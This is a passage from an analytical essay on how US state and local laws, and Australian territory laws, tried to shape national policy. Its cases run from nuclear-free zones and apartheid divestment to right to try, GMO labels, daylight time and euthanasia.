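The House of Representatives had nearly endorsed a freeze before any state voted on one. Its Foreign Affairs Committee approved a freeze resolution by 26 to 9 in June 1982, but in August the full House voted 204 to 202 to replace it with a version closer to Reagan's position. On 4 May 1983, six months after the November referendums, the House passed a freeze resolution by 278 to 149.

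The referendums may explain some of that change, but Democrats also gained 26 House seats in the same election, largely because of a deep recession, and those seats alone could have reversed a two-vote defeat. The 1983 resolution was also easier to support. According to NZPA-Reuter's *Symbolic freeze vote tied to arms cuts*, Reagan's supporters had added a clause that would end any freeze if arms reductions did not follow within a set time. Illinois Issues (1983) described the final text as neither endorsing Reagan's policy nor fully repudiating it. Reagan still declined to support it, and the Senate never passed it. Three weeks after passing the resolution, the House voted 239 to 186 to release money for the MX, a new long-range missile.

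Historians who credit public pressure with changing Reagan's policy usually mean the antinuclear movement as a whole. Lawrence Wittner argues in *Toward Nuclear Abolition* (2003) that protest in America and Europe pushed Reagan toward arms talks and milder language. The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf argues more narrowly in *Domestic Society and International Cooperation* (1998) that the freeze campaign helped bring the administration into talks on long-range weapons. But those talks opened in June 1982, before any state had voted.

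Other scholars give more weight to Reagan himself. Beth Fischer's *The Reagan Reversal* (1997) traces Reagan's softer line in early 1984 to his alarm the previous fall at how easily a nuclear war might start. Paul Lettow (2005) stresses Reagan's long-standing wish to abolish nuclear weapons. The 1987 treaty that eliminated a class of missiles also depended on Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in Moscow in 1985.

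The votes probably helped make the freeze respectable, and they gave members of Congress evidence that their constituents wanted it. They don't seem to have changed many people's choice for president. In 1984 Reagan carried every state that had endorsed the freeze, against an opponent who supported it. The federal government did not try to stop the referendums, and it is hard to see what it could have sued over, since a governor's letter imposes no burden on anyone.

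### Why Washington sued Oakland

Local governments could go further by declaring themselves nuclear-free zones. The idea began in Japan around 1960 and spread through the United States in the 1980s, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Oakland Set for Showdown With Washington Over Nuclear-Free Zone*, which counted about 164 American zones in 1989.

Most nuclear-free zones were symbolic. Nevins notes in *The Constitutionality of Oakland's Nuclear Free Zone Ordinance* that some were not legally binding and that others would take effect only if a Soviet sister city established one too. Chicago's 1986 ordinance appeared stricter because it gave private firms two years to end nuclear weapons work. But it exempted the federal government, and a survey of more than 300 Chicago firms with federal contracts found none that did such work.

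Oakland, California, is next to Alameda, then the home port for a third of the Navy's nuclear-powered surface warships, and in the same county as the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, a center of bomb research. In November 1988, 57 percent of Oakland's voters passed Measure T. It banned nuclear weapons work, reactors and the storage of hazardous radioactive material in the city, and required advance notice before anyone moved such material through it. It also barred the city from investing in weapons makers and restricted its contracts with them. The measure did not exempt the federal government, and its definition of a "person" included government agencies.

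Most Oakland politicians had not supported the ordinance, Measure T, but in May 1989 the city notified the federal government that it would try to enforce it, the first nuclear-free zone to do so, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Oakland Ban Draws Controversy*. The Justice Department sued in September, in the first federal challenge to any such zone. It argued that the ordinance undermined the Navy's ability to supply and repair ships across the Pacific and conflicted with the Constitution's war powers and with federal laws on atomic energy and hazardous cargo. In *United States v. City of Oakland* (1990), a federal district judge agreed and left only minor provisions in force.

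Nevins thought that a court more sympathetic to local safety powers might have upheld an equally broad ordinance. There was some precedent in 1985, when the highest court in Massachusetts let Cambridge ban the testing of certain chemical warfare agents, even though a local laboratory was doing that work for the Defense Department. But Cambridge was regulating one hazard in a crowded city, while Oakland had tried to control what the Navy's suppliers could make and move, which few federal judges seem likely to accept.

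Voters may be more likely than legislators to pass measures that courts will strike down. Voters approved Oakland's Measure T, Washington State's ban on imported radioactive waste and Longmont's fracking ban, and courts struck down all three. The people who draft a ballot measure don't have to satisfy a committee or a governor's lawyers, and nobody can amend it once the campaign begins.

Oakland adopted a narrower ordinance in 1992. It mainly restricts the city's own contracts and investments, and it has lasted.

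### Divesting from South Africa

American opponents of apartheid, South Africa's system of racial rule, had by then spent years trying to influence the country through state and local laws on public money. Divestment laws required pension funds to sell their shares in companies that did business in South Africa. Contracting laws denied public contracts to such companies or penalized their bids.

Counts of state and city laws against apartheid vary because campaigners often grouped governments with universities and churches. Multinational Monitor's *Divestment In Brief* (April 1986) referred to "hundreds of communities, institutions, and corporations" that had moved to divest. Roughly twenty states and several dozen cities had such a law by the end of 1986.

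Some legislatures openly wanted to change South Africa. New Jersey's attorney general said its law was meant to encourage companies to leave, so that the country would "alter its ways." The Reagan administration opposed strong sanctions, but its own lawyers concluded that such laws were constitutional. The Justice Department's *Constitutionality of South African Divestment Statutes Enacted by State and Local Governments* (1986) relied on the "market participant" doctrine, the same argument Washington State had used for its waste ban, that the state was only acting as a private business would. The argument suits divestment better than a waste ban, because a pension fund that sells its shares doesn't compel anyone to do anything.

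The Justice Department's lawyers also pointed out that a divested company loses little, since other investors will buy the shares at nearly the same price. Later research by the economists Siew Hong Teoh, Ivo Welch and Paul Wazzan (1999) supports them, finding that the South African boycott had little visible effect on the share prices of the companies involved. Divestment therefore gave those companies little reason to sue. But an Illinois law that taxed South African gold coins while exempting those of other countries did affect a coin dealer's sales. The dealer sued, and the state's highest court struck down the law.

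Contracting laws cost companies more and met more resistance from federal officials. In June 1986 the Justice Department advised that highway projects covered by New York City's contracting law could not receive federal money, even though it had just called the law constitutional, because the law interfered with competitive bidding.

Congress imposed its own sanctions in October 1986, when it passed the Comprehensive Anti-Apartheid Act over Reagan's veto. The act banned new American investment in South Africa and imports of its coal and uranium. American firms with more than 25 employees there had to follow the Sullivan Principles, a code of fair employment. The local campaigns had made apartheid a national issue, though Congress was also responding to televised repression in South Africa and large protests at the South African embassy in Washington.

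Congress deliberately left unresolved whether the federal law overrode the state ones. In July 1985, while Congress was considering an earlier bill, Senators Richard Lugar and Mitch McConnell said that federal sanctions would displace state and local laws. Senators Edward Kennedy, Alan Cranston and William Proxmire had said the opposite four days before. McConnell had withdrawn an amendment that would have settled the question. He called the amendment unnecessary, while Kennedy thought it would have lost.

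John Roberts, the future chief justice, was then a White House lawyer. Roberts (1985), in *South Africa Materials*, predicted that courts would find no preemption, because judges wanted clear evidence of what Congress intended and would find only that senators had raised the question and disagreed. He also argued that a state law could go further than the federal one without conflicting with it, since a state's refusal to invest in companies operating in South Africa did not prevent those companies from following the Sullivan Principles.

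The argument resumed in 1986, when Senator Alfonse D'Amato proposed to protect state contracting laws from the federal bidding rules and Lugar objected that the sanctions act already preempted those laws. They compromised on a clause that barred federal penalties over contracts signed in the next 90 days. The House also passed a resolution declaring that the act was not meant to preempt state or local measures.

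Baltimore's pension trustees soon brought the question to court by suing over the city's divestment ordinances. The city had ordered its three pension systems, worth about $1.2 billion, to sell their holdings in companies that did business in South Africa, which ruled out 120 of the companies in the S&P 500. A trial judge put the cost of divestment at $750,000 initially and $1.2 million a year after that, or about 0.1 percent of the funds' value.

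Maryland's highest court upheld the ordinances in *Board of Trustees of the Employees' Retirement System v. Mayor of Baltimore*. Judge Eldridge (1989) reasoned that the 90-day clause would have been pointless if the act had already voided state laws. The trustees also argued that Baltimore was intruding on foreign policy, citing a 1968 Supreme Court decision against an Oregon inheritance law under which state judges had examined and criticized foreign governments case by case. Eldridge answered that Baltimore had made a single decision about its own money, and that its effect on South Africa was minimal.

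The court therefore upheld divestment partly because divestment had so little effect. New Jersey's stated aim of pushing companies out of South Africa would have been harder to defend than Baltimore's aim of avoiding investments its residents found offensive. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

### The Burma law and the president's bargaining power

In June 1996, Massachusetts enacted a law on Burma, also called Myanmar, modeled on its earlier South Africa law. Burma's military government had jailed its opponents and ignored an election it lost in 1990. The law required the state to keep a list of companies doing business in Burma and generally not to buy from them. Listed companies could still win some contracts, but their bids carried a 10 percent penalty (Center for the Study of Federalism, *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council (2000)*, 2006), so a listed firm bidding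 $100,000 would lose to an unlisted one bidding $109,000. Several companies, including Apple, cited the law when they left Burma.

Three months after Massachusetts acted, Congress passed its own Burma sanctions. They ended most American aid and let the president ban new American investment if repression got worse. The president could waive the sanctions for national security reasons and lift them if Burma made progress on human rights and democracy.

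The National Foreign Trade Council, a business group, sued Massachusetts in 1998. It represented 580 companies, according to Cultural Survival, and a few dozen of them were on the state's list. The briefs listed in the United States Court of Appeals ruling show that many on both sides saw the case as a test. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the National Association of Manufacturers and the American Petroleum Institute supported the companies. Los Angeles, Philadelphia and Oakland supported Massachusetts.

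In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), the Supreme Court held unanimously that federal law preempted the Burma law. Congress had not expressly forbidden state sanctions, but the Court gave three reasons why the state law was an obstacle to what Congress wanted.

1. Congress had given the president control over sanctions so that he could tighten or relax them as Burma's behavior changed. Massachusetts's penalties applied at once and had no end date. If Burma's rulers made concessions, the president could not offer them full access to the American market in return, because he could not lift the state's penalties. He had, in the Court's words, "less to offer and less economic and diplomatic leverage as a consequence."
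2. Congress had limited what it would punish. It aimed at new investment by Americans and left existing business alone, along with contracts to buy or sell goods. Massachusetts penalized both, and it penalized foreign companies too.
3. Congress had told the president to work out a common strategy with other countries. The European Union and Japan had instead complained to the World Trade Organization about Massachusetts, and American diplomats had to spend time on that quarrel.

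The first reason is the most persuasive, but it is broad, because any state sanction the president can't lift reduces what he can offer, even if only slightly. That reason also undercuts Roberts's 1985 argument that a state may go further than Congress, since the Court objected to exactly that. The president could likewise ease the 1986 sanctions on South Africa in return for progress. Massachusetts relied on that history, but the Court replied that it had never ruled on whether the South Africa measures were valid.

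The difference between the apartheid and Burma episodes may have been more political than legal. In the 1980s the House had voted to protect the state anti-apartheid laws, and few companies wanted to defend doing business with apartheid in court. Burma was less well known, and the sanctions against it had angered major trading partners. By the time the Burma case reached the Supreme Court, the Clinton administration had taken the companies' side.

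FindLaw's *State Foreign Policies After the Burma Case* argued that the federal government might never have responded to Burma without pressure from the states. That seems to give Massachusetts too much credit, since senators had proposed sanctions before its law passed. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Foreign Affairs Federalism and Well-Meaning Mischief* (2000) also suggested that the law had done little to change federal policy. The trade council's president hoped the ruling would "help put an end to state and local efforts to make foreign policy." But the Court had avoided the broader constitutional questions, and Spiro (2000), in *U.S. Supreme Court Knocks Down State Burma Law*, doubted that the ruling would settle the matter.

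In 2003 the Court struck down a California law that required insurers to disclose policies they had sold in Europe around the time of the Holocaust. President Clinton had made agreements with European governments to settle claims on such policies voluntarily, and the majority held that California's law interfered with those agreements. An agreement with a foreign government can therefore displace state law in a way an ordinary executive order can't. The vote was 5 to 4, and the Congressional Research Service's *State and Local Economic Sanctions* calls the decision's scope unclear.

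### Sudan, where Congress gave permission

In 2005 Illinois passed a law in response to mass killings by Sudan's government and allied militias in the Darfur region. The law barred state and local pension funds from investing in companies that did business in Sudan. It also barred the state treasurer from depositing money in any bank that did not require its borrowers to certify that they had no such business. The trade council sued again in August 2006. Sudan Tribune's *US businesses challenge Illinois sanctions on Sudan* (2006) reported that the council's members included Boeing and Caterpillar, both then based in Illinois.

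In *National Foreign Trade Council, Inc. v. Giannoulias*, Judge Kennelly (2007) struck down the whole Illinois Sudan law. The deposit rule conflicted with federal sanctions on Sudan much as the Burma law had conflicted with federal sanctions on Burma. Kennelly rejected the companies' argument that the pension rule interfered with foreign policy. PLANSPONSOR's *Court Blocks Illinois Sudan Law* reports that he saw no evidence that selling shares would affect any company's decision to operate in Sudan. The pension rule still failed because it also bound city pension funds, so Illinois could not claim to be managing only its own money. Baltimore had avoided that problem by giving orders only to its own funds.

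The lawsuit was predictable from the earlier cases. Oakland had burdened the Navy and Massachusetts had burdened the companies on its list, and each was in federal court within two years. Nobody sued over a governor's letter, or over Chicago's ban on work that no Chicago firm was found to do. In each of the big cases, the administration also sided with the injured party.

Congress sided with the states on Sudan, even though the companies had just won in court. In 2006 the House had passed a clause to protect state sanctions on Sudan, but the Senate dropped it, according to the Congressional Research Service (2007). Lugar chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee at the time. After the Illinois ruling, states and Darfur campaigners could show that the legal danger was real. Opinio Juris' *Divesting Federal Foreign Affairs Power?* (2008) describes the whole Sudan campaign as under a "constitutional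 cloud" left by the Burma case.

The Sudan Accountability and Divestment Act became law on 31 December 2007, without a recorded vote against it. It lets states and cities divest from companies in specified industries in Sudan, including oil, power and military equipment, and declares that federal law does not preempt such measures. It does not authorize a general refusal to buy from companies that do business there, which Massachusetts had tried with Burma. Divestment also cost companies the least, so the trade council's members had less reason to fight it. Illinois had by then repealed its law, and Congress later gave states similar authority to divest over Iran (Congressional Research Service, 2012).

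In his *Statement on Signing the Sudan Accountability and Divestment Act of 2007*, President Bush (2007) objected that the act might be read as shielding state divestment from federal oversight. But the act meets the main objection in *Crosby*, because the states' authority lapses if the president certifies that Sudan has met certain conditions, including an end to attacks on civilians. A president negotiating with Sudan can therefore offer an end to state divestment along with the federal sanctions.

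## Three state campaigns aimed at Congress: right to try, food labels and daylight time

Congress let states divest from Sudan only after a court had ruled against one of them. Campaigners for three other causes aimed at national policy from early on. They wanted access to experimental drugs for dying patients, labels on genetically engineered food, and year-round daylight saving time. States passed laws on each, although federal law largely controls medicines, food packaging and timekeeping. Congress passed a drug law modeled on the states' laws, overrode the state labeling laws, and has not yet decided on year-round daylight saving time.

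### Right to try

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally keeps a new medicine off the market until it has passed three phases of human trials, which can take ten years. Abigail Burroughs died of cancer in 2001 without getting an unapproved drug that her doctors thought might save her. Her father founded a group that sued the FDA, arguing that the Constitution gives terminally ill patients a right to such drugs. A panel of federal appeals judges agreed in 2006, but the full court reversed the decision a year later.

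The Goldwater Institute, a libertarian think tank in Arizona, then promoted a model bill called Right to Try to state legislatures. Colorado passed the first version unanimously in May 2014. Wyatt (2014) reported that the case of Nick Auden, a Colorado man who died of melanoma while seeking an experimental drug, had helped inspire the law. Louisiana, Missouri, Michigan and Arizona followed within the year, and about 40 states had such a law by the spring of 2018.

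The model bill let doctors prescribe and companies supply any drug that had completed the first phase of trials, which mainly checks safety in a small group. It also gave them some protection from lawsuits under state law. It did not require companies to supply the drugs or insurers to pay for them, and it could not lift the FDA's restrictions, so a company that relied on it could still be breaking federal law.

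Sam Adriance, then a law student, thought the bills had a different purpose. *Fighting for the "Right To Try" Unapproved Drugs* (Adriance, 2014) argued that the movement was using state legislatures to persuade federal officials, who would see that respectable politicians backed the idea. Adriance also considered whether the laws might work anyway, as state marijuana laws did once federal prosecutors mostly left growers alone. But marijuana growers had a profitable product to sell, while a drug company would risk its relationship with the FDA, and a drug that had cost about $1 billion to develop, for a few sales to very sick people.

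Adriance was right about the strategy. Senator Ron Johnson of Wisconsin sponsored a federal version, and the Senate passed it without objection in August 2017. President Trump asked for it in his 2018 State of the Union address. His vice president, Mike Pence, had signed Indiana's law as governor. The House passed the bill 250 to 169 in May 2018, mostly with Republican votes, and Trump signed it on 30 May.

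The federal act lets a patient who has a life-threatening illness, has run out of approved treatments and cannot join a trial get certain unapproved drugs without the FDA's permission. The state laws could not remove the need for that permission. The drug must have completed the first phase of trials and still be in active development, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Expanded Access and Right to Try*. The act also limits how the FDA may use these patients' results when it reviews the drug, so that companies need not fear that a death will hurt their application.

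Bioethicists objected that the FDA was not the main obstacle. Its expanded access program already let doctors request an unapproved drug for a patient. According to FactCheck.org's *No Evidence for Trump’s Right to Try Claim* (2026), the agency approved 17,806 of 17,964 single-patient requests in fiscal years 2019 to 2023, or 99 percent. An FDA official told the Senate in 2016 that the agency usually granted emergency requests over the phone and took a median of four days for the rest. Drug companies refuse patients far more often than the FDA does, and neither the state laws nor the federal act requires companies to provide the drug.

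Companies also have reasons to want the FDA involved. Alison Bateman-House, a bioethicist at New York University, pointed out that the agency can see confidential results from other trials and change a risky treatment plan before a patient starts it. The American Society of Clinical Oncology, which represents cancer doctors, opposed the laws because they removed that protection without improving access.

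Nobody outside the government knows how many patients have used the federal route. FDA's *Annual Summary Reporting Requirements Under the Right to Try Act* (2022) requires companies to report how many patients they treated, but the agency publishes only the number of drugs. According to FDA's *Right to Try Annual Reporting Summary*, companies supplied 12 drugs under the act from May 2018 to the end of 2022, four in 2023 and five in 2024. When reviewing applications, the agency did not use patients' results from any of the 21.

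Holly Fernandez Lynch, a medical ethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, told FactCheck.org that there had been "a handful of reported cases." President Trump said in May 2026 that the law had saved thousands of lives, but the White House offered no evidence. In a survey of 238 community oncologists, 14 percent had tried to use right to try, which suggests somewhat more interest than the FDA's figures do. But 46 percent had tried expanded access, and patients may not have received the drug in every attempt.

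Even Jeffrey Singer, a doctor who backed the 2018 act, finds the record "far thinner than the rhetoric" in the Cato Institute's *Patients Have a Right To Try. Why Can’t They Use It?* But he credits the campaign with making expanded access better known and pushing the FDA to simplify its application, which now takes about 45 minutes. The FDA proposed the shorter form in February 2015, nine months after Colorado acted, which fits his account, but the agency was also under pressure from families who had publicized their own cases.

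The states thus persuaded Congress to pass a law that is itself close to symbolic, because it removed a legal barrier that seldom stopped anyone. The Goldwater Institute has since promoted a second model bill in the states, for treatments designed around one patient's genes. Arizona was the first state to pass it, in 2022.

### Vermont's food labels

Since 1992 the FDA has held that food from genetically engineered crops needs no special label, because such crops do not differ in any consistent way from others. Scientific reviews have found no evidence that the approved crops are less safe to eat. Campaigners for labels argued that shoppers should be able to choose, and they began with state ballot measures. They lost in California in 2012, in Washington State in 2013 and in Oregon in 2014, the last by under 1,000 votes out of about 1.5 million. Food and seed companies heavily outspent them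 each time.

Connecticut and Maine passed labeling bills in 2013 that would take effect only if enough other states passed similar laws. Connecticut required four other states, at least one of them on its border, and the northeastern states with such laws needed a combined population of 20 million. Maine required five contiguous states, counting itself. The only state Maine borders is New Hampshire, so Maine's law could not start without a New Hampshire law, and the New Hampshire House rejected a labeling bill in January 2014. These conditions kept each state from paying for a lawsuit alone and its grocers from facing rules that applied nowhere else. Neither law ever took effect.

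Governor Peter Shumlin of Vermont signed Act 120 on 8 May 2014, and it was to take effect on 1 July 2016 whether or not other states passed similar laws. It required companies to disclose genetically engineered ingredients in words on packaged food, with fines of up to $1,000 a day for each product that didn't comply. The act exempted meat, milk and restaurant meals. The Grocery Manufacturers Association and other trade groups sued within weeks. In April 2015 a federal judge, Christina Reiss, declined to block the labels, but she thought the act's separate ban on calling such food "natural" probably violated the First Amendment.

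Vermont had about 625,000 people, roughly 0.2 percent of the national population, but its labeling law affected companies far outside the state. Food makers usually ship to regional warehouses that supply stores in several states, so a special Vermont package required separate stock and risked a fine if an unlabeled package reached a Vermont store. A company could instead label its food everywhere, change its ingredients or stop selling in Vermont. General Mills announced in March 2016 that it would label nationwide because labeling for one state would cost too much. Mars, Kellogg and ConAgra made similar announcements around the same time.

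The two sides disagreed widely over the cost of national labeling. The Corn Refiners Association paid for a study that put it at more than $1,000 a year per household, assuming that companies would replace ingredients to avoid the label. An estimate for Consumers Union, which supported labeling, was $2.30 a year per person, assuming that companies would mostly just print the words. The companies that announced labels in 2016 took the cheaper route of printing the words. Their bigger worries were that shoppers would read the label as a warning and that other states would require different wording.

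Meanwhile, the food industry had been seeking a federal law to preempt state labeling rules. In July 2015 the House voted 275 to 150 for a bill that would have done so and left labels voluntary. The Senate version got only 48 of the 60 votes it needed in March 2016. With Vermont's start date approaching, Pat Roberts, a Kansas Republican, and Debbie Stabenow, a Michigan Democrat, negotiated a compromise that made disclosure mandatory. The Senate passed it 63 to 30 on 7 July, six days after Vermont's law took effect, and the House passed it a week later. President Obama signed it on 29 July.

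The federal standard was much weaker than Vermont's:

- A company could disclose through text, a symbol or a code that shoppers had to scan with a phone, while Vermont had required words on the package.
- The term became "bioengineered," which few shoppers knew.
- The definition covered food containing modified genetic material. The Agriculture Department took this to exclude sugar and oil so refined that no such material can be detected, even if they came from engineered crops.
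- The act set no fines.

The act preempted state labeling laws immediately, but companies did not have to comply with the federal rule until 1 January 2022, so labels were not mandatory for more than five years. The act also ended any prospect that Connecticut's and Maine's laws would take effect. Vermont's senators, Patrick Leahy and Bernie Sanders, opposed the act. A federal judge ruled against the Agriculture Department's approach to scannable codes in 2022, and an appeals court ruled in October 2025 that the department had been wrong to exempt highly refined foods.

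Still, before Vermont acted there was no mandatory label anywhere in the country, and the House first responded by trying to forbid one. Companies agreed to a federal requirement only because a state one was about to take effect. Carmakers similarly accepted federal rules after California limited car exhaust.

The labels may also have reduced opposition to genetically engineered food, the opposite of what many campaigners expected. *Mandatory labels can improve attitudes toward genetically engineered food* (Kolodinsky and Lusk 2018) compared surveys from Vermont and the rest of the country before and after the labels appeared, and estimated that labeling reduced opposition to the technology in Vermont by 19 percent. People may worry less about an ingredient they can avoid. The result comes from only one state, but it runs against the industry's fear that a label would work as a warning.

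### Daylight time and laws that wait for Congress

The Uniform Time Act of 1966 lets a state stay on standard time all year, as Hawaii and most of Arizona do, but not on daylight saving time, which would give it an extra hour of evening light in winter. In 2018 Florida passed a law to adopt year-round daylight saving time if Congress ever allowed it. By 2025 another 18 states, including Texas, Georgia, Oregon and Maine, had passed similar laws, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Daylight Saving Time (DST)* (2026).

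All of the state daylight time laws need Congress to act, and some also depend on neighboring states. Idaho's 2020 law depends on Washington State, which borders the part of Idaho on Pacific time, making the same change. Delaware's depends on Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Maryland doing so. The National Conference of State Legislatures (2026) told Pennsylvania lawmakers in April that Montana's depends on similar approvals in other states.

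Colorado's trigger clause made its bill possible. Ski and tourism businesses had opposed such bills for years. *Clock Changing Persists for at Least Another Year* (Reed, 2022) reports that they dropped their opposition in 2022 after legislators added a condition that four other Mountain states must change first. A ski area has little to fear from later sunrises if its competitors in neighboring states have them too. Clocks are a good example of the coordination McAdams describes, since people benefit mainly from matching their neighbors. But if every state waits for the others to change first, none will change without a national rule.

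The states could have ended the clock changes on their own by staying on standard time all year, but none of the 19 has done so. Legislators seem unsure which time they want. According to the Congressional Research Service, lawmakers in 47 states have proposed permanent daylight time since 2015, and in 42 of those states they have also proposed permanent standard time.

The Florida law led fairly directly to a federal bill. Greg Steube, who sponsored the state law as a state senator and later went to Congress, told the House that customers at a barbershop had complained to him about the clocks. In the Congressional Record (2026), he credits the law with prompting Representative Vern Buchanan, also of Florida, to introduce a federal Sunshine Protection Act. Rick Scott, who signed the law as governor, now leads the effort in the Senate.

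The Senate passed a version on 15 March 2022 by unanimous consent, a procedure that skips the roll call if no senator objects. Patty Murray of Washington cited the state laws as a reason to act. She counted California among the states that had passed one, although California's voters had only allowed their legislature to act, and it never did. The vote overstated the Senate's agreement. BuzzFeed News reported at the time that Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, would have objected if his staff had told him about the request.

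The House never voted on that bill. Frank Pallone, a New Jersey Democrat who chaired the responsible committee, told reporters that members had said to him after the Senate vote that they preferred standard time. By 2026 Pallone supported permanent daylight time, and on 14 July the House passed a new bill by 308 to 117. Several members cited the 19 state laws, and one read out the list. Brugger (2026) reports in *House votes to make daylight saving time permanent* that 22 Republicans voted no despite lobbying by the White House.

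The bill then stalled in the Senate. In October President Trump published Cotton's cellphone number and told him to get the bill passed, but Cotton still opposed it. Cotton and several northern Republicans argue that winter sunrises would come too late, after 9 a.m. in some states. ABC News' *Senate skeptical about making daylight saving time permanent despite Trump's pressure* (2026) reported on 29 October that the Senate was unlikely to act before the end of the year. If the Senate does not act, the bill lapses when this Congress ends in early January 2027.

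An earlier attempt at year-round daylight time supports the opponents' case. Congress adopted it in January 1974 to save energy, then restored standard time for the following winter after parents objected to children going to school in the dark. Pallone replied that many schools now start later and fewer children walk. The American Academy of Sleep Medicine agrees that the clock changes should stop but recommends permanent standard time, because morning light suits the body better.

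The House bill also goes further than the state laws. The states asked Congress to let each of them choose, while the bill would make daylight time the national standard and repeal the provision that lets states opt out. Only states already exempt when the bill became law could stay on standard time. Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the committee, said that a governor could call a special session to opt out before then. A separate House bill, the Daylight Act, would add year-round daylight time as an option, giving the 19 states what they asked for without imposing it on the other 31.

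British Columbia has the power to adopt permanent daylight time on its own. It passed a law on the change in 2019 and at first planned to switch together with the American states on the Pacific coast. In March 2026 most of the province switched without waiting for them.

### Why Congress treated the campaigns differently

| Campaign | Cost to an organized industry | Deadline | Support in Congress | Federal result |
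|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right to try | None, since companies could refuse | None | Republicans, with few House Democrats | Copied in 2018, rarely used |
| Vermont's labels | High for national food firms | 1 July 2016 | Enough of both parties for a compromise | Overridden after four weeks |
| Connecticut's and Maine's labels | None until triggered | None | Not tested separately | Displaced along with Vermont's |
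| Permanent daylight time | Low, and some businesses would gain | None | Both parties divided | Still undecided |

The labeling laws are the best comparison because they dealt with the same subject at about the same time. Food companies sued Vermont but not Connecticut or Maine. The main difference was the start date, so the companies were probably alarmed by having a deadline to meet rather than by the states' position on labeling. The date also forced the Senate to compromise. In March the industry's supporters could still hope to pass a voluntary labeling bill, but by July each week of delay meant more companies printing labels or pulling products from Vermont's shelves.

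Having a model text seems to have mattered less. The Goldwater Institute's bill helped right to try spread quickly, and Congress could follow its main provisions. But supporters of daylight time have had a short bill in Congress since 2018, and many states passed similar ones. A model text helps other legislatures copy a law, but it doesn't give opponents a reason to stop blocking it.

Right to try had the help of a Republican Congress and a president who wanted the bill. Daylight time has had the same president's support in 2026, and more House Democrats voted for it than for right to try, but it has stalled. The difference may be that the right-to-try act obliges nobody to do anything, so even people who thought it useless had little to lose if it passed. Food labels affected a well-organized industry that knew exactly what it wanted from Congress.

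Year-round daylight time is easier to support in a state legislature than in Congress. Golf courses, beach towns and restaurants would gain customers, but they lose nothing new by waiting another year, so no business has the urgent reason to press Congress that food makers had in 2016. People who commute or send children to school before sunrise would be worse off. A state legislator could vote for the idea knowing that nobody's clock would change, and Colorado's ski industry stopped objecting for much the same reason. But a senator from South Dakota who votes for the House bill would have to answer for the dark mornings the following winter. The 19 state laws are therefore weak evidence of what those states would accept if their clocks would actually change.

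## Australia: national overrides of territory laws on euthanasia and marriage

Two Australian territories put laws on euthanasia and same-sex marriage into effect without waiting for the national parliament. They risked having those laws overturned, unlike the American states whose daylight time laws would do nothing until Congress acted. Parliament voided the euthanasia law in 1997, nine months after it took effect. The High Court, Australia's highest court, voided the marriage law in 2013, five days after the first weddings.

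### Why a territory's law is easier to undo

Australia's constitution resembles the American one in two ways. The national Parliament may legislate for the states only on listed subjects, and under section 109 a valid national law prevails over an inconsistent state law. The list includes marriage and corporations but not murder, suicide or medical practice, so Parliament has no direct way to stop a state from legalizing euthanasia. Parliament has also left some state laws alone when it probably could have overridden them, such as Victoria's fracking ban.

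The territories have much less protection. Section 122 of the constitution lets Parliament legislate for a territory on any subject (Ferris, 2022, *Bills Digest No. 5, 2022–23*). The Northern Territory has governed itself since 1978 and the Australian Capital Territory (ACT), which contains Canberra, since 1988, but both do so under ordinary national statutes that Parliament can amend by a simple majority. A territory is in much the same position as Denton was when the Texas legislature ended its fracking ban. The nearest American equivalent is the District of Columbia, where voters legalized marijuana in 2014 and Congress then stopped the city from licensing its sale.

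The territories also have little say in Parliament. Each elects two of the 76 senators, while each state elects twelve.

### The Northern Territory's euthanasia act

In February 1995 Marshall Perron, the Northern Territory's chief minister, introduced a private member's bill to let doctors help terminally ill patients die. He resigned before the vote so that his position would not influence anyone. The assembly passed the bill by 15 to 10 on 25 May. Braun (2023), in *Looking back to look forward*, calls it the first law in the world to legalize assisted dying. The territory had less than 1 percent of Australia's population.

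The Northern Territory of Australia's *Rights of the Terminally Ill Act 1995* set strict conditions for euthanasia. The patient had to be an adult with a fatal illness, no acceptable prospect of a cure, and severe pain or suffering. A second doctor with experience of the illness had to confirm the diagnosis, and a psychiatrist had to confirm that the patient did not have treatable depression. The patient had to wait seven days before signing a request and another 48 hours before receiving help to die. The doctor then had to stay until the patient died.

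The act required the doctor, but not the patient, to live in the territory, so a very small jurisdiction had in effect made euthanasia available to the whole country. Four people died under the act between September 1996 and March 1997. The first was Bob Dent, who had prostate cancer and lived in Darwin, the territory's capital. Another, Janet Mills, had come from South Australia.

In late June 1996, days before the act took effect, Kevin Andrews, a member of the national House of Representatives, announced that he would seek to override it. He argued that the act exposed vulnerable people to abuse and coercion. He introduced his bill on 9 September, about two weeks before Dent died. Opponents had also sued, but the territory's Supreme Court upheld the act by two judges to one, and the High Court put off an appeal while Parliament considered the bill.

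Parliament passed the override on a free vote, in which parties do not tell their members how to vote. The House approved it by 88 to 35 in December 1996 and the Senate by 38 to 33 in March 1997. Braun cites a poll in which three-quarters of voters opposed the override. But a Senate committee received more than 12,000 submissions, most of them against assisted dying, and an alliance of mostly Catholic politicians from both major parties, doctors and campaign groups lobbied hard for the override.

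The food makers who fought Vermont's labels stood to lose money, but no industry stood to lose money from the act. People with a strong moral objection can evidently also bring about a national override, at least when it needs only one vote by each house and the majority who disagree feel less strongly.

Parliament not only voided the Northern Territory's act but also removed the power of the Northern Territory, the ACT and Norfolk Island, a small self-governing territory in the Pacific, to permit euthanasia or assisted suicide. The ACT lost this power even though it had only considered a bill, in 1993. Parliament's authority to override the territories was not in doubt. The Parliament of Australia's *Legal and Constitutional policy issues* (2008), a chapter from a later Senate inquiry, treats the main question as whether the override was an appropriate use of that authority.

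Supporters of the territories spent 25 years trying to win back the power to legislate on euthanasia. Ferris counts nine bills, only one of which came to a vote. The Senate rejected it 36 to 34 in 2018. Parliament finally restored the power in December 2022, seven months after the last of the six states legalized assisted dying.

### Whether the act delayed or advanced the state laws

Braun counts 57 failed bills on assisted dying across Australia between 1993 and 2017. Victoria legalized it in 2017, Western Australia followed in 2019, and the other four states passed laws in 2021 and 2022. The long gap after 1997 does not by itself show that the Northern Territory set the cause back twenty years by provoking a defeat.

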